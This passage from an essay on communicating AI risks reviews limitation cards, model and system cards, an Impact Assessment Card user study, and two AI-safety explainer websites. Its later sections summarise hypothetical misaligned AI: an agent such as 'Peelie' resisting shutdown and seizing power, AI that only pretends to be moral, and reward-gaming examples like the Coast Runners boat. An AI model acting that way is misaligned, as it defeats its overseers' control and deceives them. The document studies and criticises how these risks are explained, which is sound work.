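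Writers can leave out conditions even when they know them. The heading of the "Plagiarism" card, "Copying rate is roughly 1%", includes only the top of the 0.1–1% range that Bjarnason gives below it. Bjarnason also names some of the products there and explains that the rate depends on how hard the developer tries to prevent copying.

The "Privacy" card includes the heading "Models can't 'unlearn', yet" and describes it as uncertain whether developers can make a model like GPT-4 forget specific data. Readers can tell from "yet" that the claim may become outdated, and from the mention of GPT-4 roughly when the card was written.

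The card format works as well for selling generative AI as for questioning it. A few months after Bjarnason's deck, the large software company SAP released its own, *Business Opportunities With Generative AI* (2023). SAP promises technology that can "co-innovate and collaborate with you" and describes the opportunities as "revolutionizing our work processes". It covers limitations in a separate deck, the *Generative AI Limitations Cards Deck*, which makes it easy to read only one of the two.

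### The case for blunt cards

Bjarnason could fairly reply that his cards had to compete with this kind of marketing. His intended reader has a boss who has heard that ChatGPT will transform the business and who doesn't want to fall behind. A carefully qualified card may be less persuasive than a sales deck with no qualifications, and lay readers may also trust the card less.

Blunt advice can also prevent losses. The "Bias & Safety" card recommends using language models inside a company rather than with customers. Air Canada would have avoided an embarrassing tribunal case by following this advice, and waiting a year to launch a chatbot would probably have cost the airline little.

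This is a good defence of the warnings, but it doesn't cover false statements about research. "Don't rely on this without checking" would have been as blunt as "Bigger is worse" and would still be true. Overstatement may also make readers doubt the good advice around it. A reader who remembers reading that AI can't handle anything new, and then hears about the Hirsch conjecture, may decide that the privacy warning was wrong too.

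Bjarnason's more recent criticism depends less on models' limitations. In *The two worlds of programming* (2026), he accepts that language models make some programming work easier, but he objects that much of the software industry has stopped caring about quality, so the models speed up bad practice. Better models wouldn't automatically refute that argument, and some might strengthen it.

### Dates, confidence and review

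Dating a card is the cheapest remedy. Naming the models and the kind of test takes a little more room, but it lets readers judge whether the evidence still applies. Three of the headings could have become short paragraphs like these:

| Heading in 2023 | A version that would have aged better |
|---|---|
| Larger AI models hallucinate more | In a 2021 test based on popular misconceptions, larger models gave more false answers. They did better on ordinary questions. |
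| AI models can't handle the genuinely new | As of May 2023, chatbots often fail when a familiar problem is reworded. Newer models may do better. |
| AI "Checkers" don't work | As of May 2023, no checker is accurate enough to justify accusing a student of cheating. |

The rewritten versions are longer and harder to remember, which is a drawback on a card. They could go under a shorter heading, as long as the text supports everything in the heading.

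Bjarnason's experience with the first edition suggests that some readers will treat "this might get fixed" as a promise, and he responded by removing the hopeful passages. It may be better to state confidence by qualifying the evidence than by speculating about the future. From "Tests of GPT-3 found this", readers can judge how far to trust a claim without being encouraged to wait for a solution. "Newer models may do better", in the second row of the table, could be misread in the same way as the passages Bjarnason removed, so a cautious writer might replace it with a date for the next review.

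Someone then has to carry out that review. Artificial Analysis (2026) offers a useful model in its ranking of AI systems, which has version numbers and a public list of changes. In September 2026, eight months after version 4, the firm published an interim version 4.2 because models were improving so quickly. It added two tests and dropped a well-known science test that had become too easy. Version 5 followed in October.

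A specialist firm can keep up that pace, but one person with a free website probably can't. Bjarnason could review the advice on bank details less often than the claims about what models can and can't do, since those claims go out of date fastest. Cards that document one system have an advantage because they can name the version they describe. A writer who has moved on to other work can at least add a note with the date and a link to something newer. Bjarnason ends the "Copyright" and "Plagiarism" cards by reminding readers that he isn't a lawyer, and he could probably have added that he wrote them in 2023.

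## A one-page card for the risks of an AI system

A model card describes a single AI model and gives its date and version, which Bjarnason's cards lack. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers publish one with every model they release. Each card would be one or two pages long, with nine sections: basic details, intended uses, factors that may affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

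One of their two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photos. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing photos to blind people. The card rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the photos judged only how a face looked. It gives results by age and sex, using four error rates, including these two:

false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP)

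false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

TP is the number of smiling faces that the program recognises, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of unsmiling faces that it marks as smiling. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men the program marked as smiling were not smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the program missed more of their smiles. An average for everyone would have hidden both problems.

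Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would also help people affected by a model, who might use the information to seek a remedy. But an older man would have to understand what a false discovery rate is to learn that the program does badly on faces like his. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports what experts said when shown a standard card. One compared it to "a summary of an academic paper". Another thought it was fantastic for an engineer but wasn't sure what the engineer's client would need.

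Developers also often leave out the information lay readers could use most easily. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance measures, but only about 60% mentioned uses for which the model is unsuitable.

### System cards of 300 pages

A system card does the same job for a deployed system, and leading developers now publish very long ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, has 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz reviews these documents regularly but admits to skipping parts. The card Anthropic published in September had more than 200 pages, according to his *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. By contrast, *Learning From the Best*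 (2026) found that the median card for the most downloaded models on Hugging Face had 451 words.

The June card's headings include "AAV capsid packaging prediction" and "Unverbalized awareness of being evaluated or graded". Specialists need this detail to check the company's conclusions, and a two-page card would have no room for it. Other readers can turn to the two-page executive summary, which is easier to follow and includes some bad news, such as that the model had got worse in some ways at responding to people who talk about suicide. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the model's instructions on its own website, claude.ai. A company that builds its own product on the same model would need to know that.

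Developers also revise these documents after release. Sixteen days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected the summary's description of one kind of risk from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded its account of the limitations six days later, explaining that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Anyone who read the card before then would have to return to it to find the added explanation.

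### Rewriting model cards for policymakers

In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace propose a plain-language model card for politicians and officials. They wrote the paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum. They quote the model card for Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which describes it as "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". In their rewrite, the model "uses mathematical functions to predict meaningful relationships between text segments".

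The rewrite is easier to read but hardly more useful. It leaves out that the later training was meant to make the model more helpful and safer. A politician could not learn from either version how often Llama is wrong, or about what. Brooks and colleagues intended the passage only as a basis for follow-up questions, and their full template has sections on performance and on known limitations, risks and biases. The other sections cover the model's purpose, its data, its effects on society and its foreign competitors.

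They make a better case with an example of what a card left out. LAION, a nonprofit, publishes huge collections of images and captions for training AI. In 2023, researchers found child sexual abuse material in its data. In September 2024, a model trained on LAION data had more than a million downloads from Hugging Face, but its card did not mention the finding. The card's only warning was that links in the collection might lead to "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". Plainer words would not have helped readers, because the card left out the crucial fact.

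Brooks and colleagues want the US standards agency NIST to design the template and companies to adopt it voluntarily. They did not test a policy card on any politicians.

### How the Impact Assessment Card was designed

The most thoroughly tested card for lay readers comes from a team based mainly at Nokia Bell Labs, the telecoms company's research arm. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents the card as a short alternative to the impact assessment report, a long document that describes what a proposed AI system would do, whom it might harm and how its owner would limit the harm.

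The team began with three focus groups of four people each. The twelve participants were five AI developers, three experts in legal compliance and four members of the public. All lived in Europe, and the team found them through a company mailing list and referrals. The participants listed what they wanted from a card, read a report on an imaginary system that looks for crime hotspots in CCTV footage, and sketched a card for that system on paper. One developer suggested printing the card on the box of a smart speaker and showing ChatGPT's card to new users just before they finish signing up.

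The researchers drew eight requirements from these sessions and revised their design over several rounds.

| Requirement | How the revised card meets it |
|---|---|
| Data | A grid lists the data collected and marks which items are in use and which identify a person |
| Model | The model's performance appears next to the data it uses |
| Benefits | A grid shows who enjoys each benefit |
| Risks and mitigations | Each risk has a safeguard beside it and marks for the people affected |
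| Reporting and governance | Contact details, the company's registered address and certificates |
| Accessible communication | Short phrases, a plain description of the system and a coloured risk bar |
| Accessible medium | High contrast, and a QR code that leads to the full report, including a Braille-friendly version |
| Cultural inclusivity | No icons for types of data, and colours chosen from research on warnings in different cultures |

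The top of the page shows the system's name, its purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The middle covers the benefits, risks and technical details, and the bottom lists the contact details and certificates.

After the study, the team made a card for an imaginary system that helps officials allocate housing benefits. The card lists bias from past decisions as one risk, with a monthly check using an audit tool as the safeguard. It also gives the system's "precision" as 85%, defined as the share of approved applicants who are eligible. An applicant can work out from this that about 15 in every 100 approvals would be mistakes. The card also defines "recall", the figure she would need to find out how many eligible people the system turns away.

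The first version of the card had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11, suitable for readers aged 16 or 17, although the designers had limited each phrase to 11 words. If the formula counted each phrase as a sentence, the words must have averaged at least 1.9 syllables, so the difficulty came from long words such as "biometric". The paper does not give a grade for the version people tested.

### The study with 235 people

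Bogucka and colleagues recruited 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public through the website Prolific. The public sample matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails about imaginary supermarket systems, using a card for one and a full report for the other. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park.

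The developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, recommending the system or advising against it. Members of the public wrote to the people who had installed it, thanking them or asking them to remove it. Everyone chose which side to take and had to give reasons in 50 to 250 words.

Two of the paper's authors scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing whether its writer had used the card or the report. They looked for an account of how the system would be used, a clear recommendation, risks, ways to reduce the risks, and clear writing. Their scores agreed 85% of the time, and they settled the disagreements in meetings with the wider team. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the report and the second is for the card.

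| Average result | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality (out of 5) | 2.17, 3.53 | 2.31, 3.59 | 1.91, 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 2.61, 3.53 | 2.95, 3.26 | 1.57, 2.34 |
| Time to read and write | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s |
| Usability (out of 100) | 59, 67 | 58, 69 | 49, 63 |
| Share who preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

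Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails, on average, than experts who used the report. Experts still did better than the public when both had the card. The usability scores come from a standard questionnaire on which 68 is about average, so members of the public found even the card slightly harder to use than a typical product.

Some participants wanted more than a page. One developer found the card a little simple and worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". People who wrote against a system had about 42% lower odds of preferring the card than people who wrote in favour. Perhaps they needed more evidence to make their case, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

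### What the email scores measure

The scoring favoured the card because it counted risks and safeguards. An email needed at least two of each to count as "good", and more than two of each for a higher score. The card lists risks and safeguards side by side, so a writer could pick several in a few seconds. The report covered the same topics at greater length, and they took more work to find. The scores therefore partly measure how easily people could find material to copy. It is useful for a document to make this easy, but finding material is only one part of understanding a system.

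The scorers were also generous. They gave a 4 to an email arguing against the number-plate system and credited it with more than two safeguards. The email mentions only two, physical shields and shorter data storage, and describes both as costly and not much help.

Blind scoring prevented the scorers from openly favouring the card, but they may sometimes have recognised its phrases in the emails. The team also wrote the comparison report. They based it on published examples, but a better-edited report might have narrowed the gap. People with no stake in the card should repeat the study with a report that a company has published.

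A better email doesn't show that its writer holds truer beliefs about the system. Emails for and against the systems scored almost the same on average (3.01 and 3.00), although two people who disagree about whether a supermarket should install a system can't both be right. Neither system existed, so nobody could check the participants' beliefs against its record. If a card exaggerated the face scanner's accuracy, readers could still write excellent emails based on the false figure. In a stronger test, readers would predict which errors occurred, and how often, in a real system with a known history of errors.

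The card's presentation may also reassure people. Bogucka and colleagues thought public debate emphasized risks too much, so they put the benefits prominently above them. The marks showing whom a risk affects assume that the safeguards are in place. One participant, whose email received a 5, saw the weakness of this approach and told the ethics committee to "judge the system by what happens when it fails". An extra column showing who would be harmed if a safeguard failed would take little space.

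### Short cards and trust

Bogucka and colleagues cite another experiment, from 2023, that tested length separately from layout. Vanessa Bracamonte and others showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card. People found the longer versions harder to understand and interpret, but the shorter ones made them trust the AI slightly less.

Lower trust is a problem only if the system deserves more, and someone who has read four lines about a system has good reason to be cautious. The long card may have gained trust simply by looking thorough, even though readers understood it less well than the short one. Higher trust is therefore not by itself a good reason for a company to publish the long version.

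The Impact Assessment Card offers a compromise by linking to the report with a QR code. The study gave people either the card or the report, so it doesn't show how many would follow the link.

### What food, energy and privacy labels suggest

Some designers want something shorter than a card. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes a label for AI models inspired by the EU's energy label, which grades fridges and washing machines by letter and colour. The institute, a German research centre, acknowledges that critics have questioned the effectiveness of other labels and AI trust seals, and it considers testing essential.

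A fridge label works because engineers can measure every fridge's electricity use in the same way, and most buyers use a fridge for the same thing. The risk of a language model depends much more on its use. The same chatbot could draft Doreen's letters to customers or decide who gets a job interview, and a single grade would be wrong for one of those uses. The Impact Assessment Card avoids this problem by describing one particular use. But a general chatbot has too many uses for each to have a card, so somebody has to choose which ones get one.

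Readers could similarly mistake the card's risk bar for a safety score. The card puts the housing system in the "high risk" class because the system helps allocate an essential public benefit and can affect people's fundamental rights. This legal category is based on what the system is for, so two housing systems would belong to the same class even if one made ten times as many mistakes.

Labels that companies fill in themselves can be unreliable, as app privacy labels show. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare in its App Store what data their apps collect. In January 2021, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post spot-checked about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen labels that were misleading or wrong. A game called Satisfying Slime Simulator had the best possible privacy label but was sending information to Facebook and Google. Its label was easy to read,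 so a clearer design would not have protected anyone.

### Who fills in the card

Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and thought standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term. They also allowed developers to withhold trade secrets and details of training data. They recommended using cards alongside outside audits and tests designed to make the model fail.

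The Impact Assessment Card depends on its author in the same way. A company could list three mild risks and omit a serious one, and the page would still look complete. The certificates at the bottom help only if the certifier checked the claims above them. The contact details are more useful because customers can use them to report a harm that the company left out.

An informed outsider can write a card too, and it needn't take long. In an experiment for *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged roughly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The experiment tested whether better cards led more people to use a model, but the sample was small and the results differed between the two batches. An outsider has less reason than the developer to hide a model's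 faults, but may not know about them.

System cards already include some work by outsiders. Anthropic's June card reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an independent evaluator, but Anthropic decided how to summarise their findings. A one-page card could at least mark which claims an outsider had checked.

### An interactive atlas

In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) tried to avoid choosing between a short card and a long report. Their website shows 138 uses of facial recognition, from unlocking a phone to tracking poachers, as dots on a map. A five-part story explains the technology and sorts the dots by level of risk. Readers can then search the map, point at a dot for a brief description, or click it for a card listing that use's benefits, risks and safeguards.

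Language models wrote most of this content. The team had first asked 40 people to think of uses, who together came up with only 22 and mentioned far more risks than safeguards or benefits. Two of the authors and six colleagues then checked the generated lists and judged 93% of the risks, 95% of the safeguards and 82% of the benefits to be correct. These high percentages are less reassuring than they look, because the checkers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.25 for risks and 0.23 for safeguards.

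In the user study, 70 people tried the Atlas and another 70 tried a dashboard modelled on existing displays of AI risk. The Atlas scored 68 for usability and the dashboard 50. Among Atlas users, 53% agreed that it had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32% of dashboard users. The dashboard was designed without the Atlas's balance of risks and benefits, so it was unlikely to do better on that question. The figures also record only users' own impressions. Some participants said that the Atlas didn't help because they already had strong opinions about facial recognition, and others wanted more detail about each use.

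People spent longer with the Atlas than with the dashboard, which the researchers took as a sign of engagement. In the later study of the card, Bogucka and colleagues counted less time as a success. Both interpretations can be right, since a shopper at a checkout has less time than someone exploring a website at home. But people also spend longer on a page when they are lost, and only a test of what they had learned could distinguish engagement from confusion.

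## Two explainer sites on the dangers of advanced AI

The Impact Assessment Card describes one system with one job, such as reading number plates in a car park. It takes longer to explain why an AI system that nobody has built yet might kill everyone, because the reader has to follow an argument with several steps. Two free websites try to explain this to people without technical training. AISafety.info has several hundred short articles by paid writers and volunteers. *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* is a three-part illustrated series by Nicky Case, whose earlier work includes the popular explanatory games *The Evolution of Trust* and *We Become What We Behold*.

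### Who makes the sites

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started AISafety.info, first called Stampy, with people from his online community. According to *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, some people told them Stampy would not be serious enough for serious readers, so they built a more professional-looking version.

*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all*, a 2023 funding application from AISafety.info, lists about $100,000 in earlier grants, with $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. Both funders support work on existential risk. The money paid for five to ten "distillation fellows", who condense research into short answers. Miles would oversee quality control, and the team hoped to consult more experts.

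The team also asks for comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers know the subject well and already worry about it. Those readers can catch technical mistakes, but they are poor judges of what will confuse a newcomer. One early reader, who tried to imagine having no background, asked what "increasingly capable" AI systems were capable of.

The site had 15,000 visitors in 30 days in 2023, before the team had promoted it to Miles's YouTube audience. It has since run short of money. An undated fundraising page for Stampy's AI Safety Info begins "Stampy is about to die" and says that a skeleton crew has halved its spending to $6,000 a month. The page shows $375 raised of a $40,000 goal. The team also promises to finish a chatbot "that MIRI is happy with". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that nobody should build superintelligent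 AI until someone knows how to control it.

Case made the series with Hack Club, a worldwide community of teenage programmers. The introduction and Part 1 came out in May 2024, Part 2 in August 2024 and Part 3 in December 2025. Case wrote it for "warm, normal, fleshy humans" and calls it "slightly opinionated". It has comics starring a Robot Catboy Maid, footnotes that pop up beside the text, and expandable boxes for digressions.

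It also has optional flashcards, which come back at growing intervals. If the interval doubles after each successful review, fifteen reviews extend it to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 days, about 90 years, though Case admits that people's memories don't work quite that well in practice. The cards show readers whether they remember an explanation or only enjoyed it, but not whether the explanation was right. Bjarnason's quiz for his parents had the same problem.

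Case corrects the series publicly. The 2024 text used a picture of four coloured objects to show what image generators couldn't draw. In December 2025 Case added a note saying the passage was no longer true, along with a correct picture that ChatGPT had produced on its first attempt. The broader historical claims are less precise. Case describes AI before 2000 as all "logic" (step-by-step reasoning) and AI after 2000 as mostly "intuition" (recognising things at a glance). A reader on LessWrong thought some of the examples were cherry-picked and would have dated the change to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The reader also noted that Case admits to oversimplifying.

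### How an AI could end up with the wrong goal

Both sites argue that an advanced AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. Researchers call the task of preventing this the alignment problem.

AISafety.info's long introduction spreads the argument over three articles. The site's *AI may pursue goals* explains why an AI would have goals. A tool follows directions, while an agent chooses its own actions to bring about some outcome. Anyone can turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep thinking of actions that make a goal more likely and to carry them out. Companies have a reason to do this, because requiring a person to approve every step slows a system down. Some companies were already developing agents that click and type in a web browser, and the team expects some people to build agents just "for the heck of it".

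AISafety.info's *AI’s goals may not match ours* gives three reasons why those goals might be wrong:

1. Developers can't look inside a model and see what it values. Nobody can read a goal off the billions of numbers that training produces.
2. They don't know exactly what to ask for. Someone could write a whole page about what makes a good car, forget to mention noise, and get a car that deafens its driver.
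3. They don't know how to make an AI care about what they ask for. If they train it to act morally, it may learn only to look moral and avoid getting caught.

AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* then explains why a wrong goal would be dangerous. Its example is Peelie, a robot whose only goal is to peel oranges. Peelie would seek money for oranges and knives, and would try to persuade people never to switch it off, since it can't peel oranges when it's off. It would have a reason to seize the building it's in, and then the country, in case people there stopped it from seizing the building. Peelie illustrates "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a powerful system reasons to gather resources and resist interference. The team adds that Peelie is an illustration and that people are unlikely to build such a machine.

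The short introduction, AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety*, replaces Peelie with an AI that must make sure its owner never runs out of coffee. It also gives a real example, in which researchers trained an AI to get a high score in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, the boat went round in a loop collecting power-ups.

This is a good example of the second difficulty, but not of the third. The boat did what its training rewarded, so the mistake was in the reward the researchers chose. It isn't evidence that an AI with the right reward would learn to want something else. The short introduction still uses it to illustrate a gap between intended goals and "the goals they actually learn".

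Case's introduction begins with a comic in which Ham the Human tells the Robot Catboy Maid to keep the house clean. The robot works out that humans cause the mess and throws Ham out. The text then separates two ways for things to go wrong, a distinction that AISafety.info's short introduction blurs. An AI can achieve its goal in a way that is logical but that nobody wanted, as the robot and the boat did. Or training can leave its skills intact but its goal broken, and it then pursues that goal skilfully. Footnotes give the technical names, "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization".

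It leaves out the explanation of why AI systems would become agents, and the robot in the comic has a goal from the start. Case also chose a milder ending, in which Ham loses his house, while the coffee drinker's story leads into a section on human extinction.

The examples on both sites share a weakness. AISafety.info's older answer, *Why would an AI do bad things?*, describes an AI that eradicates cancer by killing everyone who could get it. Like the robot maid, this AI seems to take an instruction much too literally. Anyone who has used a chatbot may find this silly, because a chatbot asked how to keep a house clean will suggest a cleaning rota rather than evicting anyone. But the argument doesn't require a misunderstanding, since an AI could know exactly what Ham meant and not care. The long introduction makes this point with the AI that only pretends to be moral, though such an AI is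 harder to draw.

Two readers raised objections on LessWrong. One asked why Peelie couldn't have a second goal of not harming humans. The team agreed that a key question was whether a superintelligence would place significant value on humans, and said the threat would be much smaller if it did. The other reader imagined a superintelligence that adopted the teachings of Jesus, shared out the world's wealth and dismantled its weapons. This reader thought such an AI would conflict with how people behave, but wasn't sure that would be bad.

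Case anticipates the second objection by writing "humane values" instead of "human values", and admits agreeing "80%" with people who think current human values are bad. This separates what an AI should value, a question for philosophers, from how to make it value anything in particular. A title such as *AI's goals may not match ours* leaves it unclear whom "ours" includes.

### What the team promises its readers

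AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site to dangers on the scale of human extinction from future AI systems that can outsmart people and that act in ways their designers and users did not intend. A 2024 version gave ChatGPT as an example of what the site was not about. The newer version drops the example and adds that many smaller risks are also significant.

The team says it aims to inform people about the risk of extinction "rather than to advocate for any particular policy to address it". It wants the content to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and to represent all the major positions where they disagree.

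The team describes its purpose differently elsewhere. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* says it will "explain and build a case" for existential risk. In its *Community Feedback Request*, the team asked LessWrong readers to comment on both introductions, which it meant to be concise, non-combative and "a frank presentation of our beliefs". On the Effective Altruism Forum, the team offered the site as a "buddy" to people tired of explaining the risk to their friends. In its 2023 funding application, it mentioned that campaign groups would use the site's content on social media. It also said the project might do harm by convincing people that AI is very powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard. The team counts this as a failure, so it wants its readers to reach a particular conclusion.

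None of this breaks the team's promise not to advocate a policy, which still allows it to argue that the danger is real. But a reader who sees only the word "inform" may expect the team to do more than avoid advocating a policy.

When the team asked for feedback, readers discussed the length of the introductions. The short one takes about 16 minutes to read. The long one has 14 articles of three to five minutes each, or 42 to 70 minutes in total. One reader pointed out that people have so many different objections that an article answering them all will be too long to finish, but someone whose "pet objection" goes unanswered "won't be persuaded".

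The reader suggested collapsible sections, whose titles show that an answer exists without making everyone read it. The team asked whether links to other pages would work instead. The reader thought links interrupted reading more but might suit material that most people would skip. When another commenter shared a page with an extreme amount of collapsible text, the reader warned that it would be too much for ordinary people.

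This is sensible advice, and Case's expandable boxes already work much the same way. But the people in the discussion treated objections as things that keep readers from the right conclusion. A collapsible section could also quote a critic's best argument.

### Can a site about extinction be neutral?

Someone who doubts that informing can be separated from advocating could argue like this:

1. Every explainer has a topic, and the choice of topic suggests what deserves attention.
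2. Writers can quote only a few experts, and the ones they choose set the range of opinion that looks respectable.
3. The material has to come in some order. Objections that come late have to overcome an impression the reader has already formed, and people who leave early never see them.
4. A page that ends by inviting readers to help assumes that something is wrong.
5. Writers can't avoid choosing a topic, experts, an order and an ending, and each choice influences readers.
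6. Therefore, informing people about extinction risk always means advocating concern about it.

The first four points all apply to AISafety.info. The topic is narrow by design. The list of tags on AISafety.info shows 29 articles on existential risk and 4 on misuse. (To the team's credit, it also shows 60 on objections.)

The choice of experts matters more. "All of the major positions" means positions within AI safety, and many people join that field because they think the danger is real. They know a lot about the subject, but they aren't a random sample of people to ask whether AI is dangerous. The site's chatbot has the same limitation. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot searches a curated set of AI safety sources and has a language model summarise what it finds.

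Dissenting experts appear near the end of the sixth of seven sections in *A case for AI safety*. The page then closes with a link to a section called "How Can I Help".

The argument shows that no site is perfectly neutral, but not that all sites are equally partisan. A website about earthquakes also has a topic, and it may end with advice on fixing bookcases to the wall, but it can still report honestly that nobody knows when the next big earthquake will come. Choosing a topic affects what readers think about without settling how likely they should think a danger is. The other choices are matters of degree. A writer can name the critics, put them in the first section and explain their reasons.

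The usual reply to the demand for neutrality is that false balance misleads people too. False balance means presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one. A television programme that gives a doctor and an anti-vaccine campaigner ten minutes each can leave viewers thinking that doctors are evenly divided over vaccines. On this view, writers who believe that AI may well kill everyone should say so and give their reasons. Readers can then take the writers' opinions into account, which they can't do if the writers pretend to be neutral.

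Extinction risk from AI differs from vaccine safety because there is no comparable body of evidence to settle the question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and three other experts each answered the question, and three of the five said no. A writer could find a panel to support almost any impression. Giving the worried and the sceptical equal space wouldn't create the kind of false balance it does with vaccine safety, but it also wouldn't tell readers how many experts hold each view.

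The case for openness is sound, but it depends on writers disclosing their views where readers will see them. AISafety.info's team used the phrase "a frank presentation of our beliefs" when writing to people who already knew the project. The title of the public page, which includes "A case for", is a fair hint, but the page ends with the statement that the website "aims to inform people and cut through the confusion". Case's "slightly opinionated" appears near the top of the introduction, where every reader can see it. Neither disclosure tells readers what the author left out, so openness can't replace a fair account of the other side.

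### Two pages and five rules

*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) provides a ready-made test for pages like these. The researchers drew on their work at Cambridge on how people respond to uncertainty, narratives and different sources of evidence. They want to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. They wrote for scientists and officials, in *Nature*, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table applies the five rules, as listed in Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy*, to AISafety.info's short introduction, as it stood in April 2025, and to the introduction of Case's series.

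| Rule | *A case for AI safety* | Case's introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Urges readers to "pay attention" and invites them to help | Urges readers to act, but is open about having opinions |
| Balance, but not false balance | Names eight worried people and no critics | Names five worried researchers and two critics, and describes AI's benefits at length |
| Disclose uncertainties | Cautious at the start, much surer later | Admits that a forecast is a guess |
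| State evidence quality | Calls the coffee story contrived, but gives little evidence for many factual claims | Has detailed footnotes, but sometimes claims more than they support |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Explains that a dangerous AI needn't be malicious | Corrects five misconceptions |

*A case for AI safety* is poorly balanced. It gives dissenters two short clauses, one for those who think human-level AI is decades away and one for those who think people can control it like any other technology. The next paragraph refers to "this growing consensus among experts". The page calls Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio "godfathers of AI" and mentions their Turing Awards, but not that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with them, thinks they are wrong. The team knows about the disagreement, because AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* cites LeCun and Andrew Ng, a founder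 of Google Brain, in its footnotes.

The page's wording also becomes more certain as it goes on. Its subtitle says that smarter-than-human AI "may come soon and could lead to human extinction". Four sections later, the page states that "the exact path to defeat matters less than its inevitability". The second statement applies only if a superintelligence is already pursuing its own objective against humanity, but someone skimming the page could easily miss that condition. Elsewhere, the page presents social media's harm to teenagers as settled fact to show what relentless optimisation does, although researchers still argue about how much harm there is.

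The team could fix the worst problem by replacing "growing consensus" with one sentence: "In one study, worried experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptical forecasters at 0.12%." Readers would still learn that serious people are worried.

Case is more balanced. The main text names LeCun and Melanie Mitchell as top researchers who reject these fears, and a footnote gives LeCun's reason: "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Case also warns that a list of famous names is an appeal to authority, useful only for rebutting the idea that nobody serious is worried.

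Case is funny but clear about uncertainty. Case suggests that AI as capable as Einstein might arrive within 30 years, but admits in a footnote to having more or less made the number up. The next footnote cites forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2033. A reader who opened the footnotes would have known not to rely on the 30-year figure. It looks much too long after the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, at least for mathematics.

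The main text is less careful than the footnotes. Case writes that AI can analyse medical scans "as well or better than" specialists, but the review cited in the footnote found the two equivalent, with AI detecting 87.0% of cases of disease and specialists 86.4%. Case also writes that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk that "literally everybody dies". The survey behind that figure, of 2,778 researchers, asked about extinction together with other terrible outcomes, such as humanity permanently losing its power. Case also says deepfakes have swung an election, which would be very hard to prove.

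Correcting misconceptions can also persuade people. Most of Case's five corrections answer reasons for dismissing AI safety, such as the idea that only science fiction fans worry about it. But in one, Case tells readers that the AI of 2024 was not a huge threat to their jobs or safety.

The team and Case could object that the first rule asks too much, because a writer who avoids persuading people in real danger may seem to be neglecting a duty. Blastland and colleagues don't ask communicators to have no opinions. In a passage reprinted by the climate scientist Curry (2020), they ask whether experts in the pandemic had always been explicit about "their own values". But they want researchers to put "good, clear and ethical communication above popularity and unwarranted simplicity", as quoted by The Communication Initiative. There is also a practical reason to avoid persuasion. A site about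 a real danger needs people's trust more than most sites do, and Egger, in *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information*, says researchers lose that trust when they seem to be on a mission.

### Critics who would choose another subject

Some critics think both sites focus on the wrong problem. LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." Andrew Ng makes a milder objection in *Existential risk I don't get it*, comparing today's fears to a wave about ten years earlier, when Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. He acknowledges that today's wave is more intense and has the support of prominent scientists.

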